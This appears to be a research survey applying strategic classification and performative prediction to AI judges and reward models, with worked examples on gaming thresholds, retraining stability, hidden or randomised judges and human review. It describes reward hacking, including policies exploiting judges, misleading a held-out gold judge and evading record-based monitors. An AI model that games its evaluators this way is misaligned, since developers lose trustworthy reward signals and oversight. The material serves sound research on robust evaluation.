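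The zero-error theorem requires that the ambiguous region be bounded and that every agent in it be able to leave by improving. For a policy, this means being able to write a clearly good answer to every prompt where quality is in doubt. If a prompt is too hard, the policy can't improve enough, and gaming may be the only way to raise its score. The judge also has to observe the causes of quality directly. A program can test code by running it, but a judge reading a historical claim often has to infer its truth from signs such as detail and tone. All the experiments simulate the agents' responses, although some use real data on applicants' income and age.

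Góis and colleagues also ask whether agents benefit when the institution anticipates their moves. If agents care only about passing, they lose, because the stricter classifier accepts fewer of them and takes more effort to satisfy. But a borrower who gets a loan and then defaults is worse off, so the model subtracts a later loss from the payoff of agents who pass without deserving to. In the example, passing is worth 0.5, and agents on average prefer the strict classifier once the later loss exceeds about 0.43. In ordinary training against a judge, this loss is zero because only the score affects the update.

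### Agents who want the right verdict

Someone using a film recommender wants accurate recommendations, which the system is also designed to give. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends the basic game to cover such cases. Its agents may have private information and may want something other than acceptance. Aligned agents, for example, want the classifier to be right.

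They call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier does at least as well after agents change their features as the best classifier would have done on the original features. In their simplest example, each user has a rough idea of their own true label and changes their features to get the matching prediction. Suppose the best classifier is right 80% of the time on the original features, while users are right about themselves 95% of the time. If every user can make the necessary change, accuracy rises to 95%. If users were right only 70% of the time, their changes would lower accuracy to 70%. When incentives are aligned, the system benefits from explaining its classifier clearly, since users can then make more effective changes.

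A language model may have information that its judge lacks, such as whether it looked up a date or guessed it. An aligned model would mark the guess as a guess, but training it to produce outputs the judge accepts doesn't reward this if the judge scores marked guesses lower. Developers could instead reward the model when the judge's verdict is correct, but they would need to know the correct verdict on at least some outputs, from human labels or an independent check.

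### Longer answers and confident answers

The distinction between causes and signs of quality is harder to apply when one change affects both. For example, when a policy adds a missing step to an answer, the step makes the answer clearer, and the extra length is a by-product. A judge that rewards length may still bring about this improvement if adding missing steps is the easiest way to write more.

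Adding words to an answer improves it only while there are missing steps to fill in. Suppose adding w hundred words changes quality by 2w − 0.5w². Quality peaks after 200 words, with a gain of 2, and returns to its starting level after 400. A policy that adds 300 words has a net gain of 1.5, so by the definition of Miller and colleagues the judge has incentivised improvement, even though the last 100 words made the answer worse. The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured also rose and then fell. For a judge used in training, the effect of the next update on quality is more informative than whether the whole change counts as improvement.

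A confident tone is harder still to classify, because its effect depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose confidence adds 1 to the value of a correct answer by making it more useful, and subtracts 3 from the value of a wrong answer by making it more misleading. If 80% of answers are correct, making them all confident raises the average value by 0.2, which again counts as improvement, even though one answer in five is now worse. On harder prompts, where 60% are correct, the same change lowers the average by 0.6. At 75%, the gains and losses cancel out, much like the exception to the second premise above, in which a feature matters in individual cases but has no effect on average.

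So confidence can't go on a fixed list of causal or non-causal features. The judge should reward it in correct answers and penalise it in wrong ones, which requires knowing which answers are correct. If the judge can't tell, ignoring tone at least removes the incentive to sound certain about everything, but it also removes the incentive to sound certain when the answer is right.

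## Performative prediction and stable judges

A judge retrained on fresh human labels goes out of date once the policy adapts to it, so the developer has to retrain again. Performative prediction is a theory of this loop. Its main results concern whether the retraining converges, and how good the judge is if it does.

The term "performative prediction" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", brings about the thing it describes. Predictions can do this even when nobody games them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory therefore leaves out the agents, aims and costs that strategic classification models.

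### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction*. Its central object is the distribution map D, which assigns to each judge, with parameters θ, the distribution D(θ) of outputs that results from deploying it. For a judge used in training, D(θ) describes the outputs that the policy produces after training against that judge, together with their true quality. The framework assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current judge and not on earlier ones, and a later section discusses whether this is true of language models.

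A judge's performative risk is its expected error on the outputs that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the judge's loss on a single data point. The judge appears twice in this formula, because changing it alters both the scores and the outputs that receive them. Ordinary training and calibration take account only of the scores.

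A judge can be the best one in two senses. A performatively stable judge has the lowest average loss of all available judges on the outputs it induces, so retraining on those outputs leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal judge has the lowest performative risk, which is each judge's average loss on the outputs that judge induces. Neither property implies the other.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A developer can take the current policy's outputs, fit a new judge to them, and see whether it beats the current one. To confirm that a judge is optimal, the developer would also have to know what outputs every other judge would have led to.

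### A judge with one weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) contains an example small enough to solve by hand. In it, a judge predicts an output's quality q from one feature x, such as how thorough the answer looks. Without gaming, x equals q. The judge's prediction is w·x plus an intercept, and the policy responds by raising x to q + w·g without changing q, where g is how easy the output is to game. This is the best response if the policy maximizes w·x − (x − q)²/(2g), where the second term penalizes gaming.

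Let q have variance 1, and let g be independent of q with variance s². The intercept absorbs their averages, so only the variances matter. If s² were zero, gaming would inflate every output by the same amount and the judge could subtract it. The judge makes errors because some outputs are easier to inflate than others, so a high x might mean either that the output is good or that it is easy to game.

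The judge's expected squared error is (1 − w)² + s²w⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming, which grows quickly with w because a larger weight encourages more gaming and passes more of it on to the prediction.

Take s² = 1. A developer who fits the judge before any gaming sees that x equals q and picks w = 1, which makes no errors on that data. Once the policy responds, the error is 1, no better than always guessing the average quality. When the developer retrains on outputs produced under weight w, the best new weight is 1/(1 + s²w²). The stable weight, which this formula leaves unchanged, is 0.682, with an error of 0.318. The optimal weight is 0.590, with an error of 0.289.

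The next table gives the error of three judges on outputs produced in response to each of them, and on outputs without gaming.

| Outputs produced in response to | Error with w = 0.590 | Error with w = 0.682 | Error with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.168 | 0.101 | 0 |
| w = 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.263 | 0.348 |
| w = 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.318 | 0.466 |
| w = 1 | 0.516 | 0.566 | 1 |

The stable judge's weight is 0.682, and no other weight does better on the outputs that this judge brings about. The optimal judge's weight is 0.590, but on the outputs that it brings about, 0.682 does better and 0.742 fits best. Retraining the optimal judge would therefore seem to improve it, but once the policy responds to the retrained judge, the error is higher than before.

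Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the optimal weight is always below any positive stable weight. At the stable weight, the judge already fits the current outputs as well as it can, so lowering w a little barely worsens the fit, and it reduces gaming, which makes x more informative. At w = 0.590, 0.031 of the error comes from using a weight that is too low for the current outputs. The other 0.258 would remain even with the best weight for those outputs, compared with 0.318 at the stable judge.

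### Strategic classification as a special case

We can sample from the distribution map of a strategic population by drawing an agent from the original population, computing its best response to the classifier, and recording its new features with its original label. Under this map, the performatively optimal classifier is the one that is most accurate after agents respond. Perdomo and colleagues use this construction to show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework. The framework can also cover real improvement if the label changes along with the features.

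The uniform example from earlier, where agents can move up by at most 0.2 and deserve to pass from 0.5, has many stable thresholds. The optimal threshold, 0.7, is stable because it makes no errors. Every threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 is also stable. With a threshold of 0.6, the agents who started between 0.4 and 0.6 all end up at 0.6. Half of them deserve to pass, so a slightly higher threshold would reject as many deserving agents as undeserving ones, and a slightly lower one would change no verdicts. The owner therefore has no reason to retrain, even though the undeserving half pass.

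### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. It assumes that the developer finds the exact best judge for the current outputs each time, and it has three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two judges are a distance d apart in their parameters, the distributions they lead to are at most εd apart in Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
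- The loss is smooth with constant S. The gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to the judge's parameters, changes by at most S per unit of change in either the parameters or the data point.
- The loss is strongly convex with constant m. As a function of the judge's parameters, it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative m, for every data point.

If ε is below m/S, there is exactly one stable judge, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares two judges that are a distance d apart:

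1. By sensitivity, their output distributions are at most εd apart.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any fixed judge then differs by at most Sεd between the two distributions.
3. By strong convexity, a gradient difference of that size can move the best-fitting judge by at most Sεd/m.

So each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two judges by at most εS/m. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable judge from any starting point. A ratio of 0.5 cuts the distance to the stable judge by a factor of 1,000 in ten rounds, and a ratio of 0.9 does so in 66.

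Suppose the judge predicts a single number θ for every output, the true average becomes 10 + εθ after deployment, and the loss is half the squared error. This case meets all three conditions with S = m = 1, so the threshold is ε = 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining moves the judge from 0 to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and the prediction approaches 20. With ε = 1.5, it moves from 0 to 10, then 25, then 47.5, and keeps growing without limit. A stable prediction still exists at −20, but retraining moves the judge away from it.

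The conditions matter even in very simple problems. Suppose a judge predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. No prediction is stable, because the outcome never matches the prediction, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal prediction is a half. The distribution jumps at that point, so no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the sensitivity condition. Such jumps are realistic when people act on a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level.

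Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly the data depend on the model. In Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample, the loss is Syθ for θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. If θ starts positive, y is positive, so retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next round sets θ to 1. θ keeps alternating for any ε above zero, even though θ = 0 is both stable and optimal. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters makes the loss strongly convex, and retraining converges if the penalty is large enough relative to ε. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail if the loss isn't smooth, or if ε is m/S or more.

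The theorem doesn't cover the one-weight judge. The loss doesn't depend on w when x = 0, so it isn't strongly convex at every data point, and smoothness fails because x has no upper limit. Retraining can still converge. Near the stable weight, each round multiplies a small deviation by −2(1 − w), so the deviation shrinks exactly when the stable weight is above 0.5, which is the case when s² is below 4.

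At s² = 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65, converging to 0.682 in ever smaller swings. The third retraining produces an error of 0.291, almost the lowest possible, and the fourth raises it to 0.356. A developer who measured each judge's error after the policy responded could have stopped at the third, but the retraining procedure doesn't use those measurements.

Above s² = 4 the swings no longer die out. Two weights can alternate forever if they add up to 1 and their product is 1/s², which is possible only if s² exceeds 4. At s² = 16 they are about 0.93 and 0.07. The large weight leads to so much gaming that the next fit gives the feature almost no weight. The policy then gains little by gaming the feature, so the feature becomes predictive again and its weight goes back up. The error alternates between about 12.1 and 0.87. There is still a stable weight at 0.345, with an error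 of 0.655, but retraining doesn't reach it from any other starting weight.

### How bad a stable judge can be

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal judges are at most 2εL_z/m apart, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data point. The two are therefore close when the reaction is weak and the loss is strongly curved.

The bound is uninformative when L_z is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem where the only stable judge is the worst one available. The loss is −Sθz + (m/2)θ² and the data point z always equals εθ, so the performative risk is (m/2 − εS)θ². The stable judge is θ = 0, but if ε is above m/(2S), the coefficient is negative and the risk is highest at that point.

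Suppose S = m = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. The retraining theorem applies because ε is below 1. A developer who starts with θ = 10, an optimal judge with a risk of −25, will retrain to 7.5, then to 5.6, and converge to θ = 0, the worst judge, with a risk of 0. The bound allows stable and optimal judges to be up to 15 apart, which rules nothing out here, because every judge is within 10 of the stable judge at θ = 0.

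This loss is artificial, since it isn't a prediction error and can be negative. Miller and colleagues also give an example with ordinary squared error. A judge predicts a single number θ, and the outcomes have a fixed average μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so a higher prediction makes them more spread out. Retraining reaches θ = μ in a single step for any ε, because μ is the best fit to the data whatever the previous prediction was. The optimal prediction is μ/(1 + ε²), which is biased but reduces the spread. The stable judge's risk is (1 + ε²) times the optimal judge's, which makes it twice as high at ε = 1 and ten times as high at ε = 3.

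Stability is even weaker evidence of a good judge when predictions fulfil themselves. In a third example, a judge predicts each outcome as θ times a positive feature. The average outcome then matches the prediction exactly, but the spread grows with θ. Every judge is therefore stable, including arbitrarily bad ones. An AI judge would be in a similar position if the policy learned to write answers of exactly the quality the judge predicted.

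Instead of retraining, Miller and colleagues propose modeling how the data react to the judge. They first deploy various judges to estimate the distribution map, then choose the judge with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. For the one-weight judge, this takes only two deployments. The variance of x is 1 when w = 0 and 1 + s² when w = 1, so the difference gives s², and the error formula then gives the optimal weight. In a simulation of loan applicants who change their features, this method needed a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error search that didn't estimate the map still hadn't fully converged after a million. The method's guarantee covers maps where the data shift in proportion to the judge's parameters, as they do in the loan simulation.

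### Judges that are neural networks

The retraining theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the judge's parameters, but an AI judge is a neural network, and its loss is not convex in them. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this requirement by measuring the distance between judges by their predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. This measure also suits judges used in training, because two judges with different parameters but identical scores would train the policy in the same way.

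In return, the distribution map has to satisfy a stricter condition. The χ² divergence between the outputs that two judges bring about must be at most a constant κ times the average squared difference between their scores. This divergence compares the probabilities of each output, and is infinite if one judge leads to outputs that never occur under the other. Deploying a judge also must not make the outputs on which judges disagree too rare, so two judges' average squared difference on the original outputs must be at most C times their average squared difference on the outputs that any judge brings about. If the loss changes by at most M per unit change in the prediction, retraining then converges when M√(Cκ) is below m.

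Wasserstein distance would not be enough here. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which all the other conditions hold and retraining alternates between two judges forever, however small the sensitivity. Each judge in the example concentrates all the data at a single point that depends on the judge. The points are close together, which satisfies the Wasserstein condition, but the distributions share no outputs.

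Mofakhami and colleagues' original conference paper claimed convergence to a stable judge for neural networks. The corrected version proves this only if the set of available judges is convex, meaning that averaging any two judges' predictions gives the predictions of an available judge. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, and for them the proof shows convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable judge. The experiments trained networks on real data while simulating users who edit and resubmit rejected posts.

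### Stability for any reaction

All these theorems require a limit on how strongly the outputs react to the judge. Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove this limit in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by looking for a stable mixture of judges instead of a single stable judge. A mixture is a list of judges from which the developer draws one at random before each deployment. It is stable if no single judge would have had a lower loss than the mixture, averaged over the draws and the outputs that each drawn judge brings about.

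Their result applies to any no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm picks a judge in each round and sees the resulting loss, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single judge on the same data. After T rounds, a mixture that gives each of the T judges an equal chance is stable up to an error of regret/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

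The proof is short. In each round, the developer draws a data point from the distribution that the current judge brings about. The loss on this point differs from the expected loss only by chance, and these differences average out to zero. That leaves the average regret, which the algorithm keeps small for any sequence of losses, even if each loss depends on the judge just chosen. The result therefore holds however the outputs react to the judge. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for outputs that also depend on earlier judges.

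The one-weight judge at s² = 16 is a good test because plain retraining fails there. A mixture that uses the weights 0.93 and 0.07 with equal probability has an average error of 6.5. On the same outputs, a fixed weight of 0.125 would have had an error of 0.875, so this mixture is far from stable. Suppose instead that the developer changes plain retraining only by keeping the old data, so that each round trains on all the outputs collected so far and counts every round equally. This is a standard online method called follow the leader. The judge's weight starts at 1, then goes to 0.06, 0.11 and 0.16, reaches about 0.30 in the tenth round, and approaches the stable weight of 0.345.

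In the problem where the outcome always contradicts the prediction, the same method produces predictions that approach one half. No single prediction is stable in this problem, but the mixture of these predictions is stable and nearly optimal.

Allowing mixtures also avoids a computational obstacle. According to other work from 2026 that Farina and Perdomo cite, finding a single stable judge when ε exceeds m/S is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast algorithm is known. Farina and Perdomo also give the first guarantees for repeated retraining with a realistic number of samples. The earlier bound of Perdomo and colleagues required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

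A stable mixture can still have high performative risk. Regret compares the chosen judges with alternatives on outputs the policy has already produced, and leaves out how the policy would have reacted to the alternatives. The Stackelberg regret that Dong and colleagues used includes this reaction, so keeping it low leads towards an optimal judge. At s² = 16, the mixture settles at an error of about 0.655, while the optimal weight, 0.282, has an error of 0.617. This gap is small, but in the problem where the only stable judge is the worst one, it can be as large as the range of θ allows.

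The guarantee is also an average over the mixture. Individual judges may be poor, like the first one, whose error is 16 at s² = 16. The guarantee applies only if the outputs respond to the judge that the developer drew, so it does not cover a policy trained on the average score of all the judges.

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because the efficient no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use all require a loss that is convex in the judge's parameters, and a neural network's loss generally is not. Even with a convex loss, every round needs outputs from a policy that has adapted to the current judge, along with reliable labels for those outputs. If the average regret after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for gradient descent on general convex losses, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

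## The price of robustness in accuracy

In the one-weight example, the optimal judge has a weight of 0.590 and an error of 0.168 on inputs that nobody has gamed, while a judge with a weight of 1 has no error on them. Once the policy responds, the optimal judge's error rises to 0.289 and the other judge's rises to 1. A developer who compared their accuracy on a fixed set of ungamed inputs would wrongly choose the judge with a weight of 1.

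So a robust judge can lose accuracy on honest data. It may also keep making errors after the policy responds, even if the developer predicted the response perfectly. Whether these errors persist depends largely on how evenly the ability to game the judge is spread.

### Unequal ability to game

In the uniform example, where agents deserve to pass from 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 removes all error if everyone can move up by 0.2. Suppose instead that half the agents can move by 0.2, the other half can't move, and the owner can't tell them apart. At a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7, the undeserving movers who started above t − 0.2 pass, and the deserving non-movers below t fail. The error is

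0.5 × (0.7 − t) + 0.5 × (t − 0.5) = 0.1,

which doesn't depend on t. Raising the threshold stops some movers from passing wrongly and rejects equally many non-movers who deserve to pass.

| Threshold | Error if nobody can move | Error if half can move | Error if everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 0% |

If a share p of the agents can move, the lowest error of any threshold is 0.2 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. The error is therefore zero when all agents have the same ability to move and largest when half of them can move. The one-weight judge is similar because its errors after gaming come from variation in how easy outputs are to inflate.

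The owner's ignorance of who can move matters as much as the inequality. An owner who could recognise the movers would hold them to 0.7 and everyone else to 0.5, and would make no errors. The prompt gives an AI judge some of this information. A policy can pad an essay much more easily than a one-word answer, so a developer could set a stricter standard for essays. The unavoidable error comes from differences the judge can't see, such as whether a fluent answer about history rests on knowledge or guesswork.

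### What deserving agents pay

At a threshold of 0.7 with equal costs, the deserving agents between 0.5 and 0.7 must incur a cost to get the correct verdict. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures this with the social burden, the average over deserving agents of the lowest cost at which each could pass. Here, 40% of the deserving agents incur an average cost of 0.5 and the rest incur none, so the social burden is 0.2, or a fifth of the value of passing.

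The paper proves that if it always takes more effort to reach features that signal a higher chance of deserving to pass, any classifier that is more accurate after agents respond than the ordinary best classifier also imposes a higher burden. The owner can still choose a threshold in between. In the uniform example the burden is 5(t − 0.5)², so a threshold of 0.6 removes half the error with a quarter of the burden needed to remove all of it.

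The burden is unequal when groups face different costs. If one group's cost per unit of movement is twice as high, its burden at a threshold of 0.7 is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and its members who start between 0.5 and 0.6 won't find the move worthwhile, so they fail despite deserving to pass. The paper also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so under an assumed linear cost, each increase in the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

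Users bear the loss here, while the policy has no burden in this sense because it loses nothing when an update changes its outputs. Suppose a judge rejects a correct two-line proof because most good proofs in its training data were longer. The policy may learn to pad such proofs, much as a deserving agent has to change its features to be accepted. Alternatively, training may just make short proofs rare.

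The loss can be large even with a KL penalty. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to some prompt are good in a conventional way and 10% are good in an unusual way. The judge scores the conventional ones 1 and the unusual ones 0, and β is 0.2. The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty gives an unusual answer less than 0.1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.1 nats, so the penalty does little to prevent the change. Average quality on this prompt stays the same, so a quality test would not detect the loss of unusual answers. The harm appears on prompts where only the unusual kind of answer is right.

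Some methods for hardening reward models take this risk deliberately. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. They then add about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each as the loser in a pair with an ordinary answer. They don't have people check the labels, because they reason that answers far from the training data are probably bad. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, so this reasoning is mostly sound, but the remaining cases may include answers that were fine.

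Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead penalise outputs whose representations inside the reward model lie far from those of the reference policy's outputs. They found that outputs GPT-4 judged overoptimised were consistently outliers by this measure, while the trained policy's normal outputs stayed close. The finding supports this defence, though the penalty could also fall on a good answer unlike anything the reference policy writes.

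### Keeping the judge hidden

Hiding the classifier might stop agents from gaming it, which would let the owner keep the accurate threshold of 0.5. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies agents who estimate a hidden classifier from examples of its verdicts. It defines the price of opacity as the classifier's error when agents respond to their estimate, minus its error when they respond to the true classifier. If the price is positive, the owner would do better to publish the classifier.

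Suppose an owner hides a threshold of 0.7, and all agents believe it is 0.65 and can move by up to 0.2. Those who start between 0.45 and 0.65 move to 0.65 and fail. Those between 0.65 and 0.7 believe they already pass, so they don't move and also fail. Every deserving agent below 0.7 therefore fails, and the error is 20%, compared with zero if the owner had published the threshold. Only 5% of agents started in the region where the estimate and the true threshold disagree, but the error is four times as large because agents below that region move into it.

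An overestimate does less damage. If agents believe the threshold is 0.75, only those between 0.5 and 0.55 give up wrongly, and the error is 5%.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the classifier lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents whose verdict changes exceeds twice the owner's own error. In a simulation with normally distributed quality, the loss was about 50 percentage points when agents saw only a few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points once they saw around 100, even though their estimates of the classifier were nearly perfect by then. On 20,222 real loan requests with simulated changes by applicants, the loss fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of examples each applicant saw rose to 4,096.

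These owners had already raised their thresholds to allow for gaming, and their errors came from deserving agents who failed to reach the higher threshold. Secrecy can help an owner who hasn't raised the threshold. If the hidden threshold is 0.5 and agents believe it is 0.45, the undeserving agents stop short of 0.5 and nobody gets a wrong verdict, whereas publishing the threshold leads to 20% error. But if agents believe it is 0.55, 15% of all agents pass without deserving to. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy led to fewer errors than publishing, so their result is better read as a reason not to rely on secrecy than as proof that publishing is always best.

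Secrecy has a more basic problem in training. The policy already has no access to the judge's weights or instructions, but it receives a score for each output, and those scores reveal information about the judge. An output that falls just short of the threshold earns a low score and prompts another update. A run with 10,000 prompts and eight outputs per prompt supplies 80,000 scored examples. The scores can't be withheld because training depends on them.

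A developer can still keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the result. This is useful as long as it and the training judge have different weaknesses. Keeping a judge out of training is not enough on its own. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained on one judge also learned to mislead the gold judge, which was not used in training.

### Making the verdict random

A randomised judge accepts some inputs with a probability between 0 and 1. Without gaming, it is never more accurate than the best fixed rule, but Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that randomising can help when agents respond to the judge. In one example, half the agents are undeserving and have feature 1, the other half are deserving and have feature 2, and an agent who moves from 1 to 2 loses half the value of passing. Any fixed rule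 is right only half the time, because the undeserving agents move to 2 if that feature passes. If the judge instead accepts everyone at 2 and accepts agents at 1 with probability 0.5, an agent gains exactly as much as it loses by moving, so nobody moves and the judge is right 75% of the time.

The same idea works in the uniform example. Let the probability of acceptance rise linearly from 0 at a quality of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. Moving up by 0.1 then raises the chance of passing by at most 0.5 and costs 0.5, so again nobody gains by moving. The error is 5%, because only agents between 0.4 and 0.6 can get a wrong verdict, and they get one a quarter of the time on average.

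If everyone can move, a randomized rule is less accurate than the threshold of 0.7, which makes no errors, but deserving agents no longer have to move. If only half can move, agents' unequal ability to move causes a 10% error at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The randomized rule halves that error because agents who can move now behave like those who can't.

Braverman and Garg prove that when the owner counts the deserving agents' costs as well as accuracy, there is always an optimal rule under which no agent moves. Their results are for a single feature. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, point out that with any number of features the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, since the owner can put all the probability on a single classifier. Not every mixture helps, however. Tossing a coin between thresholds of 0.5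 and 0.7 still leaves 10% error when half the agents can move.

The main objection is that the owner must commit to the rule. When nobody moves, the owner sees everyone's true quality and could cut the error from 5% to zero by switching to a threshold of 0.5, but the next agents would game the new threshold. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, any randomised rule that beats the best fixed rule has this weakness. In performative prediction terms, such a rule is not stable, and a developer who retrains the judge on current outputs would undo it.

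Committing to a random rule is easier for a developer than for a bank or a university, because the developer can lock the judge's code before a run starts. But during training the policy responds to its average score over many outputs, so awarding the acceptance probability itself as a graded score would create the same incentive without any randomness. The score's gradual slope deters gaming, and it has to be shallow enough that the policy never gains more from a higher score than it loses by making the change.

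The method's accuracy therefore depends on the cost of gaming. At a cost of 5 per unit, the slope only has to cover a range of 0.2, and the error is 5%. At a cost of 1 per unit, it has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and the error is 25%. If the policy can inflate its score at almost no cost, the judge has to treat good and bad outputs almost alike to remove the incentive to game.

Braverman and Garg also suggest adding noise to what the judge sees. An institution may find this easier to commit to than ignoring information it already has. They give examples in which noise raises accuracy after agents respond. A developer could try this by showing the judge only randomly chosen passages of an answer, although this would also hide real flaws.

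### Sending doubtful outputs to people

Instead of guessing, a judge can pass a case to a person. In the example where half the agents can move, the judge could accept everyone at 0.7 or above, reject everyone below 0.5, and send the rest to people who can see true quality. Deserving agents between 0.5 and 0.7 needn't move, because a person will accept them. Undeserving agents can't reach 0.7, and they gain nothing by moving into the middle range, because a person will reject them there. The error falls from 10% to zero, and people read 20% of the cases.

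Narrowing the middle range trades fewer human readings for more errors at a fixed rate. If the judge accepts from 0.6 upward, people read 10% of cases and the error is 5%, so avoiding each error takes two human readings. The workload grows if undeserving agents move into the middle range anyway, perhaps hoping the reader will miss something. If all the undeserving movers did so, people would have to read 30% of cases.

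Outputs on which the judge abstains still need a score during training. If they get a low score, the policy learns to avoid them, and good but unusual outputs disappear as if the judge had rejected them. If they get a high score, the policy learns to produce outputs that the judge can't assess. Only a human verdict gives the right incentive, so people have to keep reading these outputs while training runs.

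The judge also has to abstain at the right times. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a verifier, such as an answer checker, labels each response as correct or incorrect. It compares two possible worlds that have the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and training algorithm but differ in which responses are actually correct. Training would produce the same record in both worlds, down to the gradients, so a monitor that uses only this record cannot identify which accepted responses are errors. Detecting them requires outside information, such as human labels or an independent test.

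Disagreement between judges is one possible source, but its usefulness varies. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement about an answer and a gold model's score for that answer. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On the attacking policy's answers it was −0.70, so greater disagreement tended to accompany lower scores. Abstaining when judges disagree could therefore catch the most extreme gaming while missing ordinary mistakes. The two judges must also have different flaws, because they won't disagree about a flaw they share.

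### The older trade-off with adversaries

A version of this trade-off is well known in research on adversarial examples. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is only slightly higher for positive cases than for negative ones, but their average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every weak feature slightly can make that average predict the wrong label.

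They prove that if a classifier's ordinary error is δ, its accuracy against this adversary is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy both on ordinary data and under attack. More data doesn't remove the conflict, because the bound holds for any classifier on this problem.

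Strategic agents would do less harm here than the adversary, because they all want a positive label and so would all shift the weak features upwards. If all can shift by the same amount, the owner can raise the threshold by that amount and keep accuracy above 99%. But if only half can shift, an undeserving agent who moved looks the same on the weak features as a deserving agent who didn't, and the owner has to rely mainly on the strong feature. The adversary can do this damage even when every case can be shifted by the same amount, because it pushes positive and negative cases in opposite directions.

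Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on images of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank with more data and eventually became a loss. Reward models usually learn from limited data on human preferences, so they may not yet have reached the point where robustness lowers accuracy.

### Measurements after training

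To measure directly how much accuracy a judge loses in becoming more robust, researchers need its accuracy on ordinary outputs and the quality of a policy trained against it. Few studies report both for judges that differ only in robustness. Most compare separate models, which may differ in many other ways.

In some of these comparisons, more accurate judges are also more robust. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges that check answers against a list of criteria. On an untrained model's answers to 2,000 medical and science prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. When a policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the judge's reward stayed close to the panel's. The panel disagreed with 15–21% of the criteria the judge newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science, but these shares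 didn't rise during training. In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) likewise found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the robot policy's later performance.

In other studies, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to its robustness in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to check whether the rewards were deserved. A small judge fine-tuned to verify answers performed well on fixed data, but the policy learned to exploit it and training collapsed. This did not happen with the same model without the fine-tuning, or with a rule-based checker. Of these results, this one comes closest to direct evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the fine-tuning was meant to improve the judge. But it comes from a single judge, and the study also found that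 simple text patterns could fool general-purpose judges.

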